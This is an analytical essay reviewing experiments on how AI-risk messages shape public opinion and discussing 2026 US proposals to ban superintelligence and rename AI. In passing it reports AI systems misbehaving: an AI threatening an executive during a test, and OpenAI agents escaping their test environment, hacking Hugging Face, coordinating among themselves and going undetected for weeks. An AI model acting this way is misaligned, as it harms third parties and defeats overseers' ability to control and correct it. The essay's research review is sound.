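Expressing each result as a share of the scale it was measured on makes the studies roughly comparable. This does not adjust for differences between the questions and the samples, so only large gaps between results mean much.

| Study | What differed between the texts | What people rated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Human-like or impersonal wording | Losing control of AI | Under 1% |
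| Bingaman and colleagues | One hopeful or fearful sentence | Support for AI | 5% |
| Hou and colleagues | Warnings or neutral articles | Losing control of AI | 10% |
| Hou and colleagues | Warnings or neutral articles | AI's effect on society | 13% |
| *Science Communication* experiment | Article on benefits or on risks | Whether benefits outweigh risks | 15% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Environmental benefits or costs | AI's effect on the environment | 25% |
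| Brodeur and colleagues | Environmental benefits or costs | Regulation of AI companies | 5% |

Texts that gave people new reasons changed their opinions more than texts that put the same reasons in different words. The most likely explanation is that a new reason gives readers another fact to take into account, such as an AI having threatened an executive in a test, whereas changing "processes" to "thinks" adds no facts.

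Readers can also supply a metaphor that an article leaves out. Three-quarters of Hou and colleagues' participants used AI at least occasionally, and people who have chatted with a machine may still think that it answers them, even if an article describes it only as outputting text. The comparisons that people volunteered to Cheng and colleagues suggest that many people have a picture of AI before a writer offers them one. A single experimental session is unlikely to replace that picture, though years of headlines might.

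An analogy can also contain an argument, because applying the relations in one case to another can lead readers to a new conclusion. Russell's asteroid comparison gives people a reason to prepare for something that may be decades away. This makes it more like the new facts in the Doomsday packet than like the change from "thinks" to "processes", so the null result for human-like wording does not show that it would fail. The results for the warnings are not evidence that it would work, either.

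None of these researchers randomly assigned people to read an explanation with or without the three-stage model. None of them tested a standard analogy for superintelligence on its own either, such as the aliens, the gorillas, the genie or the paperclip machine. The Doomsday packet did compare AI to nuclear weapons, but among pages of other material. No published experiment seems to have done either, so claims about how the model and the analogies affect the public are extrapolated from other research.

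Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could write three versions of a short primer, one with the three stages, one with the alien email, and one with neither, and give each to a different group. They would need to test whether readers could restate the argument correctly, and ask them how worried they were and which laws they supported. To have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Bingaman and colleagues found, they would need about 540 people per version, roughly three times as many as read any one of Hou and colleagues' packets.

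## Experiments on warnings that AI could end humanity

Hou and colleagues' study of wording included the Doomsday packet as a side test. Other researchers have made warnings about extinction their main subject, because people who want governments to regulate AI disagree about whether to use them. Some critics think the warnings do harm by drawing attention away from damage AI already causes.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

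That complaint goes back at least to 2022, when experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said stories about superintelligence might distract people from more pressing issues. One expert liked the "wonderful stories" in books such as Bostrom's, but added that a risk that is easy to talk about isn't necessarily the greatest one.

The complaint became much more common in mid-2023, after hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a forum post from late 2023, collects examples. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging app Signal, said a "ghost story" was hijacking attention. Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased software, worried that such talk would divert money and legislators' time. An editorial in *Nature*,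 which *Big bang, low bar* quotes at more length, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Britain's House of Lords also warned policymakers against the distraction, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

*Nature* wrote that talk of extinction suited technology companies. But Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, both called such talk a distraction. Companies can apparently benefit from either position, so it is hard to settle the matter by asking who gains.

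Blaise Agüera y Arcas and three other researchers gave one of the few explanations of how the distraction would work. People and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so one subject can take over a public debate. The forum post replies that the attention might be diverted from subjects unrelated to AI. Alarm about one danger of a technology could also make people more curious about its other dangers.

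Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the claim in three online experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short opening text. Another group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

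Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed these ratings.

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
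| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May), not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May), borderline | +0.11, not significant |

A distraction would appear as a negative effect in the last three rows, and the only one there is a fall of 0.42 points in May. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that a few could look significant by chance. After correction for this, the fall just misses the usual threshold for significance. It also did not recur in June, when more people took part and each rated every statement instead of one per category.

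Calculations from the published figures show that the June result for impact is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4 on the ten-point scale. A large distraction is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes said cautiously that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post by someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously, is less careful and treats the claim that such discussion distracts from present problems as refuted. The post also complains that Hoes called the existential warnings "sci-fi doom" when she announced the study. If Hoes had a bias, it was probably against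 these warnings, yet her data didn't show them having that effect.

The experiment can't settle the version of the claim that worries Buolamwini, because participants could give both kinds of harm the highest rating, while newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time. Participants also spent only a few minutes with five headlines, so the experiment can't show what happens when editors run extinction stories for months and print fewer about biased software. Hoes and Gilardi also recorded whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI and, in May, whether they supported AI policies. The article gives no results for either, and none of the 19 outcomes it lists tests whether people understood the argument about extinction.

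The evidence about institutions is mixed and mostly weak. *Attention on existential risk from AI* points out that President Biden's October 2023 executive order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, although extinction had been in the news for months. In the same year, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. But three of the four sessions on risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November were on topics related to existential risk. The organisers said other bodies were already dealing with present harms.

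The post also reports that when Google searches about existential risk rose, searches about copyright fell somewhat, searches about the Algorithmic Justice League rose somewhat, and searches about most other topics showed no clear change. Its writer, who works on AI policy and is closer to the side that worries about extinction, admits that other influences could explain these patterns. ChatGPT had increased interest in all AI topics, so money and attention for present harms might have grown even faster without the warnings.

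The writer came to think that the argument over whether extinction warnings distract people from bias was unimportant. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible will regard any time spent on it as wasted, even if nobody loses interest in bias, while someone who gives it a one-in-ten chance won't call it a distraction even if some people do lose interest. They disagree about the size of the risk, which an experiment on headlines can't measure.

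### Fear, hope, victims and jobs

The earliest tests of these warnings come from the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works to raise public awareness of existential risks. Its paper *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes ten surveys, in each of which 50 people in the United States or the Netherlands read one article or watched one video. Before and after, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. Their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

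In April 2023 the organisation tested seven more items on 350 Americans and reported the results in *AI x-risk in the news*. Estimates rose by about 11 percentage points after an opinion piece by Yudkowsky in *Time*, and by about 4 after a Fox News article. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive, since the Fox items raised concern least and participants trusted Fox least. But the items also differed in their arguments and speakers. One reader of the first study pointed out that Prolific's participants are mostly liberal, so the low score for Fox may reflect their politics.

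These studies had no control group. Everyone read or watched a warning about extinction and then immediately answered the same questions again, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to hear. The Observatory counted people as more "aware" if they added AI to their list of possible causes of extinction or moved it up the list, but people who had just watched a video about AI and extinction might do that without having been persuaded. It also counted people who moved AI down the list as showing no effect, so random changes of mind could only make the warnings look more successful.

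The list is more informative when people have been shown nothing first. The share of Americans who named AI among three likely causes of extinction was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. Existential Risk Observatory's latest survey, in 2026, found 34%. The Observatory calls the method rough and doesn't think the 34% means much by itself, but the rise is probably real. It suspects that more capable AI and the summer's news caused the rise. National polls found little change in the share of people who think AI is developing too fast, so people may have become more familiar with the idea of extinction by AI without many more of them turning against the technology.

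The best test of tone is Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford, which she summarises in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe because people misused it or it got out of control. The fear article focused on the dangers, the hope article stressed promising work on reducing them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

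The fear article raised people's ratings of the existential risk from AI the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Among readers of the fear article, 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The fear article also did the most to raise support for a six-month pause in AI development.

Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI in the way that one already approves medicines. Each of the three articles increased support compared with reading nothing. Average support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant, so the study leaves open which one works best. An automatically generated summary posted under her report wrongly presents this as a finding that hope "creates greater support for AI regulation".

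Roniger suggests that hope might do well because readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and thought regulation more likely to work, and people who believed those things were more supportive. That is plausible, since somebody who is convinced that disaster is coming and that no agency could stop it has little reason to want the agency. But the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the comparison between the articles, which she assigned at random, because she could not randomly assign the beliefs and emotions people had while reading. People who already favoured regulation may have found the article more believable.

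Readers of the fear and hope articles were also slightly more willing to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about the risks, though nobody checked whether they did. Lightspeed Grants, a charitable grant programme, paid for the participants in Roniger's dissertation. Roniger acknowledges that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and used only one article for each emotion. In a later comment, she says she finds it hard to draw solid recommendations from the dissertation, and suggests testing analogies, technical explanations and example scenarios against one another.

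*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an honours project, led by Tabi Ward, that tested whether it helps to focus on an individual when describing harm from AI. Each of the 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, read one short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or a chemical weapon designed with AI. Half the stories followed a single victim, and the others described the same problem with statistics.

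All the stories left people more concerned than before, but those about a single victim raised concern by only 0.06 points more than the others on the study's measure. Readers found the single-victim stories more vivid, which statistically accounted for most of the difference. The most compelling story, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one that the researchers had made up about the future instead of taking from the news.

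None of the stories was about extinction, which has no survivors and no single victim, but the researchers still draw advice about it. They recommend dropping an example familiar to Yudkowsky's readers, in which someone asks an AI to copy a strawberry down to its cells and this somehow leads to catastrophe. They prefer the argument that AI systems able to do human jobs could earn money, rent more computers and soon number in the billions. This argument may well be easier to imagine, but the experiment didn't test either one.

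Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reach a much harsher verdict on extinction warnings in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages and asked which would make the person most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and which least likely. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about existential risk came last.

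This method ranks messages well because people can't give every message top marks, but it doesn't measure how effective any message is on its own. One theme would come first and another last whether all 18 messages moved people to act or none did. Each theme's average also rests on only three messages, so a single bad one can lower it a lot. Without one mental health message that did very badly ("AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore"), that theme's average would have been about zero. Existential risk might do better with other wording, although Trippenbach and colleagues think the theme matters more than the wording.

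Their explanation is that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to things that affect them personally. They concede that nobody has directly tested these mechanisms on messages about AI. Their own results best fit the third mechanism, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern mass death but did noticeably better than messages about existential risk.

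The winning theme, job loss, also has a weakness. In focus groups, people cared deeply about losing their jobs but rarely thought of it as a political matter, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A message can therefore rank first in a test of which would make people act without actually leading them to do so.

The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they compared different things and counted different things as success.

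| Study | Compared with | Concern | Policy support | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Observatory's media tests | The same people beforehand | Estimated chance of extinction; worry | A six-month pause, in 2023 | Stated likelihood of voting, in 2023 |
| Fear, hope and mixed articles | No article, and one another | Ratings of risk | A federal agency; a six-month pause | Stated intention to read or talk about AI risk |
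| Stories about victims | Statistics on the same harms | Concern about AI risks | Not measured | Not measured |
| Jobs, children and extinction | Messages on other themes | Not measured | Not measured | Which message people said would make them act |

Roniger found that an article about catastrophe had more effect than no article, while Trippenbach and colleagues found that a sentence about extinction had less effect than a sentence about jobs. These findings can both be true because they rest on different comparisons. None of these four projects reports testing whether people could explain why AI might be dangerous, so a reader who came away with a mistaken picture of the danger, such as the Terminator, would count as a success in any of them.

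How a campaigner should use the ranking depends on the aim. A message about jobs won't teach anyone about superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues, who come from a campaign agency and two organisations that work on AI and society, accept this because they hope public anger about everyday harms will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules, which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Their example is the outcry over teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots, which belongs to the theme of children. They give no similar example for jobs, where the obvious remedies, such as retraining or unemployment pay, would do nothing to stop a dangerous AI. They also admit that campaigns could stall at shallow measures such as age limits for chatbots.

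Concern about extinction has not become a political priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in mid-2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

### What changed in 2026

The ranking predates the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that the incident gave campaigners something they had lacked. The firm held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in late July and again in mid-August. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about each part of a script as they listened.

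In July, Engagious used a script that gave warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and the firm reports that talk of future dangers no longer struck people as fearmongering.

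This fits Roniger's finding that readers gave less credit to the frightening article, since a real case makes a warning harder to dismiss. But between the rounds the firm also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the dangers sound like science fiction. Two more weeks of news had also passed. The summary omits the number of participants, the funder and the scores. It also describes the arguments in the opposing, optimistic script as weak, so the pro-safety script wasn't tested against the strongest opposing arguments.

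The most useful finding, from the first round, was that participants backed six specific measures, including government tests of AI systems and a compulsory off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So a campaign might gain support for these measures without convincing anyone that AI could end humanity. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific rules than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

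Like most message tests, this one aimed to find wording that helps one side. Blue Rose Research's survey of March 2026 was narrower. According to *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, it measured how far messages about AI and jobs moved voters towards Democratic candidates, using leading questions and a false claim about job losses. ITIF has its own position on the issue, and argues in the same piece that higher productivity necessarily eliminates some jobs. But its point about the measure holds, because a message can win votes for a party without making anyone better informed about AI or more supportive of a particular law.

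Few of these tests include counterarguments. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, included them in an informal survey of about 500 Americans. The group's post, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, calls the results "very confusing", and the group ran four rounds to make sense of them. One reader of the post noted that adding counterarguments had reversed the direction of the effect, and suggested following each counterargument with a response. A campaign that tests its messages without counterarguments may therefore overestimate how persuasive they will be when opponents reply.

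### An hour of argument instead of a headline

Urban's two-post primer takes a patient reader an evening, and he answers objections along the way. A primer like this might affect readers differently from a short warning, and there are two small pieces of evidence about this.

Noah C. Wilson ran a pilot study with a three-minute explainer on superintelligence. It used an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child who has inherited a company must pick an adult to run it and can't tell which candidates are honest. Afterwards, 52% of readers were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. This is the closest thing to a test of a standard analogy, but Wilson used only one article, so the study can't separate the analogy's effect from that of the rest of the explanation.

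The other piece of evidence comes from a much longer session, a public talk that Nate Soares gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that chatbots may be better placed to understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

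Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at the start and end of the event. Of about 180 people, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and the researchers could match the answers of 89 people across both. They asked how likely it was that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

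The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The difference comes from how the survey recorded answers. People chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so 40–60% became 50% and 60–80% became 70%. The median is the 45th of the 89 answers when they are put in order. It couldn't fall between 50% and 70%, so any rise from 50% had to be at least 20 points. Before the event, at most 44 people put the risk at 60% or more, and afterwards at least 45 did, so in principle one person moving into a higher range could have raised the median to 70%.

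Most people (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 went up and 6 went down. The mean includes those who didn't move, but among the 35 who changed, the average net rise was about 16 points, or roughly one range. So the event made about a third of the audience noticeably more pessimistic and didn't change most of the others' answers.

Scores rose most among the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject. Nine of them gave higher scores, none gave lower ones, and their average rose by 12 points. The average rose by 10 points among those with moderate knowledge and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, none gave higher scores and two gave lower ones.

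The simplest explanation is that the experts already knew the argument and had made up their minds about it, so an hour of it gave them little new to consider, while newcomers heard most of it for the first time. All the groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers did not simply have more room to rise. Newcomers may also be more impressed by a confident speaker and less able to spot a gap in the argument. By the end, people who knew less about the subject tended to give higher estimates than people who knew more, which could mean that the newcomers had learned something or that they had raised their estimates too far.

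Another problem is that the survey identified newcomers by asking people only after the event how much they had already heard about the subject. People who found the argument new and striking may have concluded that they had known little before, while those who were unimpressed may have felt that they knew it already. That would make newcomers look more persuadable than they are.

Kestin and Soares report that people also became more confident in their estimates, newcomers most of all, and interpret this as a sign of greater clarity. That may be right, but people can easily feel surer about something they have misunderstood, and nobody was asked to explain the argument. Among all 89 people, agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. This was the survey's closest question to policy, as it had none about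 a law, a treaty, a pause or anything the audience might do.

Both the speaker and the audience made a large effect more likely. Soares gave the talk, co-wrote the book and was one of the two people who analysed the answers. He is also president of MIRI, which campaigns on this risk. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and answered the same questions again after an hour in a room with him. The survey was anonymous, which helps, but people may still give the answer they think is expected. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the remaining answers would exaggerate the talk's success. The study also had no control group, such as an audience that heard a talk on another subject.

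Despite these advantages, the hour of discussion at Harvard raised the average estimate by about 6 points, roughly what the Existential Risk Observatory found after a single article or video. Newcomers' estimates rose by 12 points, close to the 11-point rise after Yudkowsky's piece in *Time*. The comparison is loose, because the Harvard question assumed unimpeded development and its audience started at 50% rather than 13.5%. But it gives no reason to think that an hour of discussion changes estimates more than a good article does.

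Longer engagement might still help the change last. The Observatory cites earlier persuasion research in which about half of such effects persisted, but it didn't check its own participants later, and Kestin and Soares report no second survey of the Harvard audience. Contacting the same 89 people a month later would have been difficult because the survey was anonymous.

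## "Superintelligence" in campaigns, a bill and a presidential order

Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The wording echoes a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. The statement ranks the risk with pandemics and nuclear war, but it doesn't mention superintelligence or propose a policy. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, and so did researchers who had asked AI companies to pause.

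### What campaigners asked for

In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on laboratories to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the pause didn't happen quickly. Its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". A draft bill that the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) published in March 2026 quotes both texts.

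The Center for AI Safety wrote about AI in general and asked people only to take a risk seriously. Few people would have signed a ban on AI in general, because it would have covered spam filters and translation software. The 2023 letter was about products that companies were preparing to build and sell. A ban on superintelligence takes nothing away from people who use AI today, which may be why Meghan Markle and Steve Bannon could both support it. The change from "AI" to "superintelligence" may not be the only reason for the stronger request, since different people wrote the texts and AI became far more capable between 2023 and 2025.

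The 2025 statement describes superintelligence much as Bostrom does, as AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Its conditions for lifting the ban are vaguer, since it doesn't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus or how to measure public support. Poll results on superintelligence depend so heavily on the options offered that a company and a campaign group could each produce a survey supporting its own position.

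The version of the draft bill that Sanders introduced on 25 March would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Neither this version nor the draft, which quotes the statement, would have restricted superintelligence. Inspectors can easily tell whether someone is building a data centre, but when Sanders and Casar proposed six months later to ban superintelligence itself, they needed a definition that officials and courts could use.

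### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they argued mainly from the summer's incidents. They quoted messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another, such as "We should obey collective", and pointed out that the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Urban had to invent Turry to show readers a machine working against its makers, while Sanders and Casar could quote from a log. (The quotations also make the software sound like a band of conspirators, which is hard to avoid when the software produced the words.)

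The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, justify the prison term by saying it is similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety used the nuclear comparison only to show how much attention the risk deserved.

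Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary released with the announcement, applied the term to systems that "match or exceed" people's mental abilities at a wide variety of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most primers call a machine that matches people across a broad range of tasks AGI, so the bill gave the name of the third stage to the second. The 23 September release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance "across most domains". This is closer to the third stage, but it still includes a machine only slightly better than people at a little over half of all mental work, whereas Bostrom's definition requires a machine to be far better at virtually all of it.

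Both versions include an alternative test of whether the system could disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. A system could meet this test without being better than people in most domains, so the bill covers a danger that the three-stage model leaves out.

Neither version of the definition requires a system to resist being shut down, although Common Dreams mentioned such resistance when describing the bill. Sanders and Casar list it separately, as a dangerous ability that the new department would require companies to remove, so their ban would also apply to a superintelligence that always obeyed. The likely voters who supported the bill in September's poll answered about two weeks before the sponsors published the later definition, and some may have been thinking only of machines that disobey.

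### Whether a regulator could apply the definition

To decide whether a system exceeds human performance across most domains, a regulator would need to choose which humans to compare it with, list the domains and find a test for each. The result would depend heavily on the list. GPT-5 got full marks in only two of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten areas of cognition, far short of "most". A regulator who divided mental work by occupation could get a much higher count for the same system, because many occupations consist largely of reading, writing and calculating. The system's developer would argue for whichever list made it look weakest.

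Nobody can directly test whether a system could disempower humanity. Officials could only test for skills it would need, such as hacking, and infer the rest. A system that behaved well only during tests might pass.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", some of which officials could test for today. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Existing systems might already have some of them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the banned traits.

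The sponsors largely support this objection when they write that AI can already get round restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. "Deceive humans" is especially broad, since a chatbot that bluffs well in a card game has that capacity. Sanders and Casar could reply that they want companies to remove these abilities from today's systems too. That policy is coherent, but it goes well beyond banning a hypothetical machine, and people who support a "ban on superintelligence" might not expect it to cover a chatbot they already use.

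The most enforceable part of the bill is its computing threshold. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a total that a regulator could check from the company's records without measuring intelligence. Ten thousand chips that each performed a thousand trillion operations per second would pass it in less than 12 days. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, sets its limit for "advanced" systems ten times higher, according to a summary on Congress Docket. The Senate bill's definition of artificial superintelligence includes superhuman cognitive performance and long-term autonomous operation, so it is closer to what primers describe.

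The number of operations used to train a system is only a rough guide to what it can do. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. If that continues, a system that takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched in two years by an equally capable one that takes about a ninth as many and would not be covered by the pause. S. 2938 partly addresses this problem by letting the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of advanced AI for Congress to approve.

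### Where the bill stands

The bill has not become law. Landes lists it as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, and both were still in committee in November, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* also reported that month. Unfinished bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so unless this one passes by early January 2027, Sanders and Casar will have to introduce it again.

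The midterm elections improved the bill's chances. In September, the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats have since won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But ending debate on a bill in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats also may not all support the ban, which comes from the party's progressive wing. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Congress to confront the risks of superintelligence, called for "a more measured approach", though it praised Sanders and Casar.

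In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees emerging bipartisan support for several kinds of regulation, including bans on superintelligence, but considers the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain. It also mentions an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two, so the 56% could include voters who were angry about their electricity bills and had never heard of superintelligence.

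### Executive Order 14434

On 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would replace the word "artificial" because it makes intelligence sound fake. On 29 September he signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, reports, websites and other documents that are not laws.

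Trump argues in the order, which the Hindustan Times printed in full, that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when scientists named the field, and that they do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. He wants the name to reflect their "limitless opportunities". According to the newspaper, he also wants to improve the public's opinion of AI at a time of anger over electricity prices and jobs, a reason that does not appear in the order. His remark at the UN that the new name "sounds much better" fits this explanation.

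The order changes the name, but for now "Super Intelligence" has the same legal definition as "artificial intelligence" in existing federal law, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. Trump's reasons are about the most advanced systems, but this definition also covers the spam filters and airline pricing programs that Urban used as examples of narrow AI.

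Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that reflects the abilities described in the order, and to advise whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out that only Congress can change the law. Its *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns that a broader or narrower definition could change which products existing laws cover. For example, if Congress replaced the current definition with one that covered only the most advanced systems, a law about AI might stop applying to a simple program that screens job applicants. It is unclear whether the adviser has delivered the proposal, and the order does not say whether the government will publish it.

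Otherwise the order has little legal effect. It imposes no duties on private companies and sets no penalties. Some agencies have begun to comply, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which posted a notice that it was updating its communications. Because the order also tells the executive branch not to "acknowledge" the old terms, Arnold & Porter advises companies that deal with the government to check the wording of their proposals and filings.

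The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* includes critics' two main objections to the name. Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, thinks it exaggerates what AI can do and doubts that the public will adopt it. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thinks it suits developers, who have good reason to call their products super, but is "just marketing". White House spokesperson Liz Huston replied to such criticism by saying that the government should use a name that reflects the technology's "full promise and opportunities". Her reply explains why a government might want a flattering name, but doesn't address Coghlan's objection that this one exaggerates what AI can do.

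Trump has since gone much further than his order. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that on 27 October he complained about the *Wall Street Journal*'s wording and promised to officially ban the old term "in all relevant documents, and everything else". On 28 November, the day his adviser's proposal was due, he attacked Fox News host Shannon Bream for repeatedly saying "artificial". Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* quotes his claim that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory".

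The SEC regulates companies that sell shares to the public, so it has no obvious way to tell a news presenter what to say. According to the Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), the SEC could issue guidance to companies, or have its staff ask those that still write "AI" to explain why. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details. Some of the reactions in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* concern free speech more than accuracy. Billy Binion, a reporter for Reason, compared the plan to the language policing that conservatives dislike in progressives.

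### One word for two kinds of machine

A week before signing the order, Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Casar responded the next day that experts were warning superintelligence could kill countless people, and that Trump wanted to encourage it. If Trump meant AI in general, he had promised only to support an industry, but Casar treated the promise as support for the machine his bill would ban.

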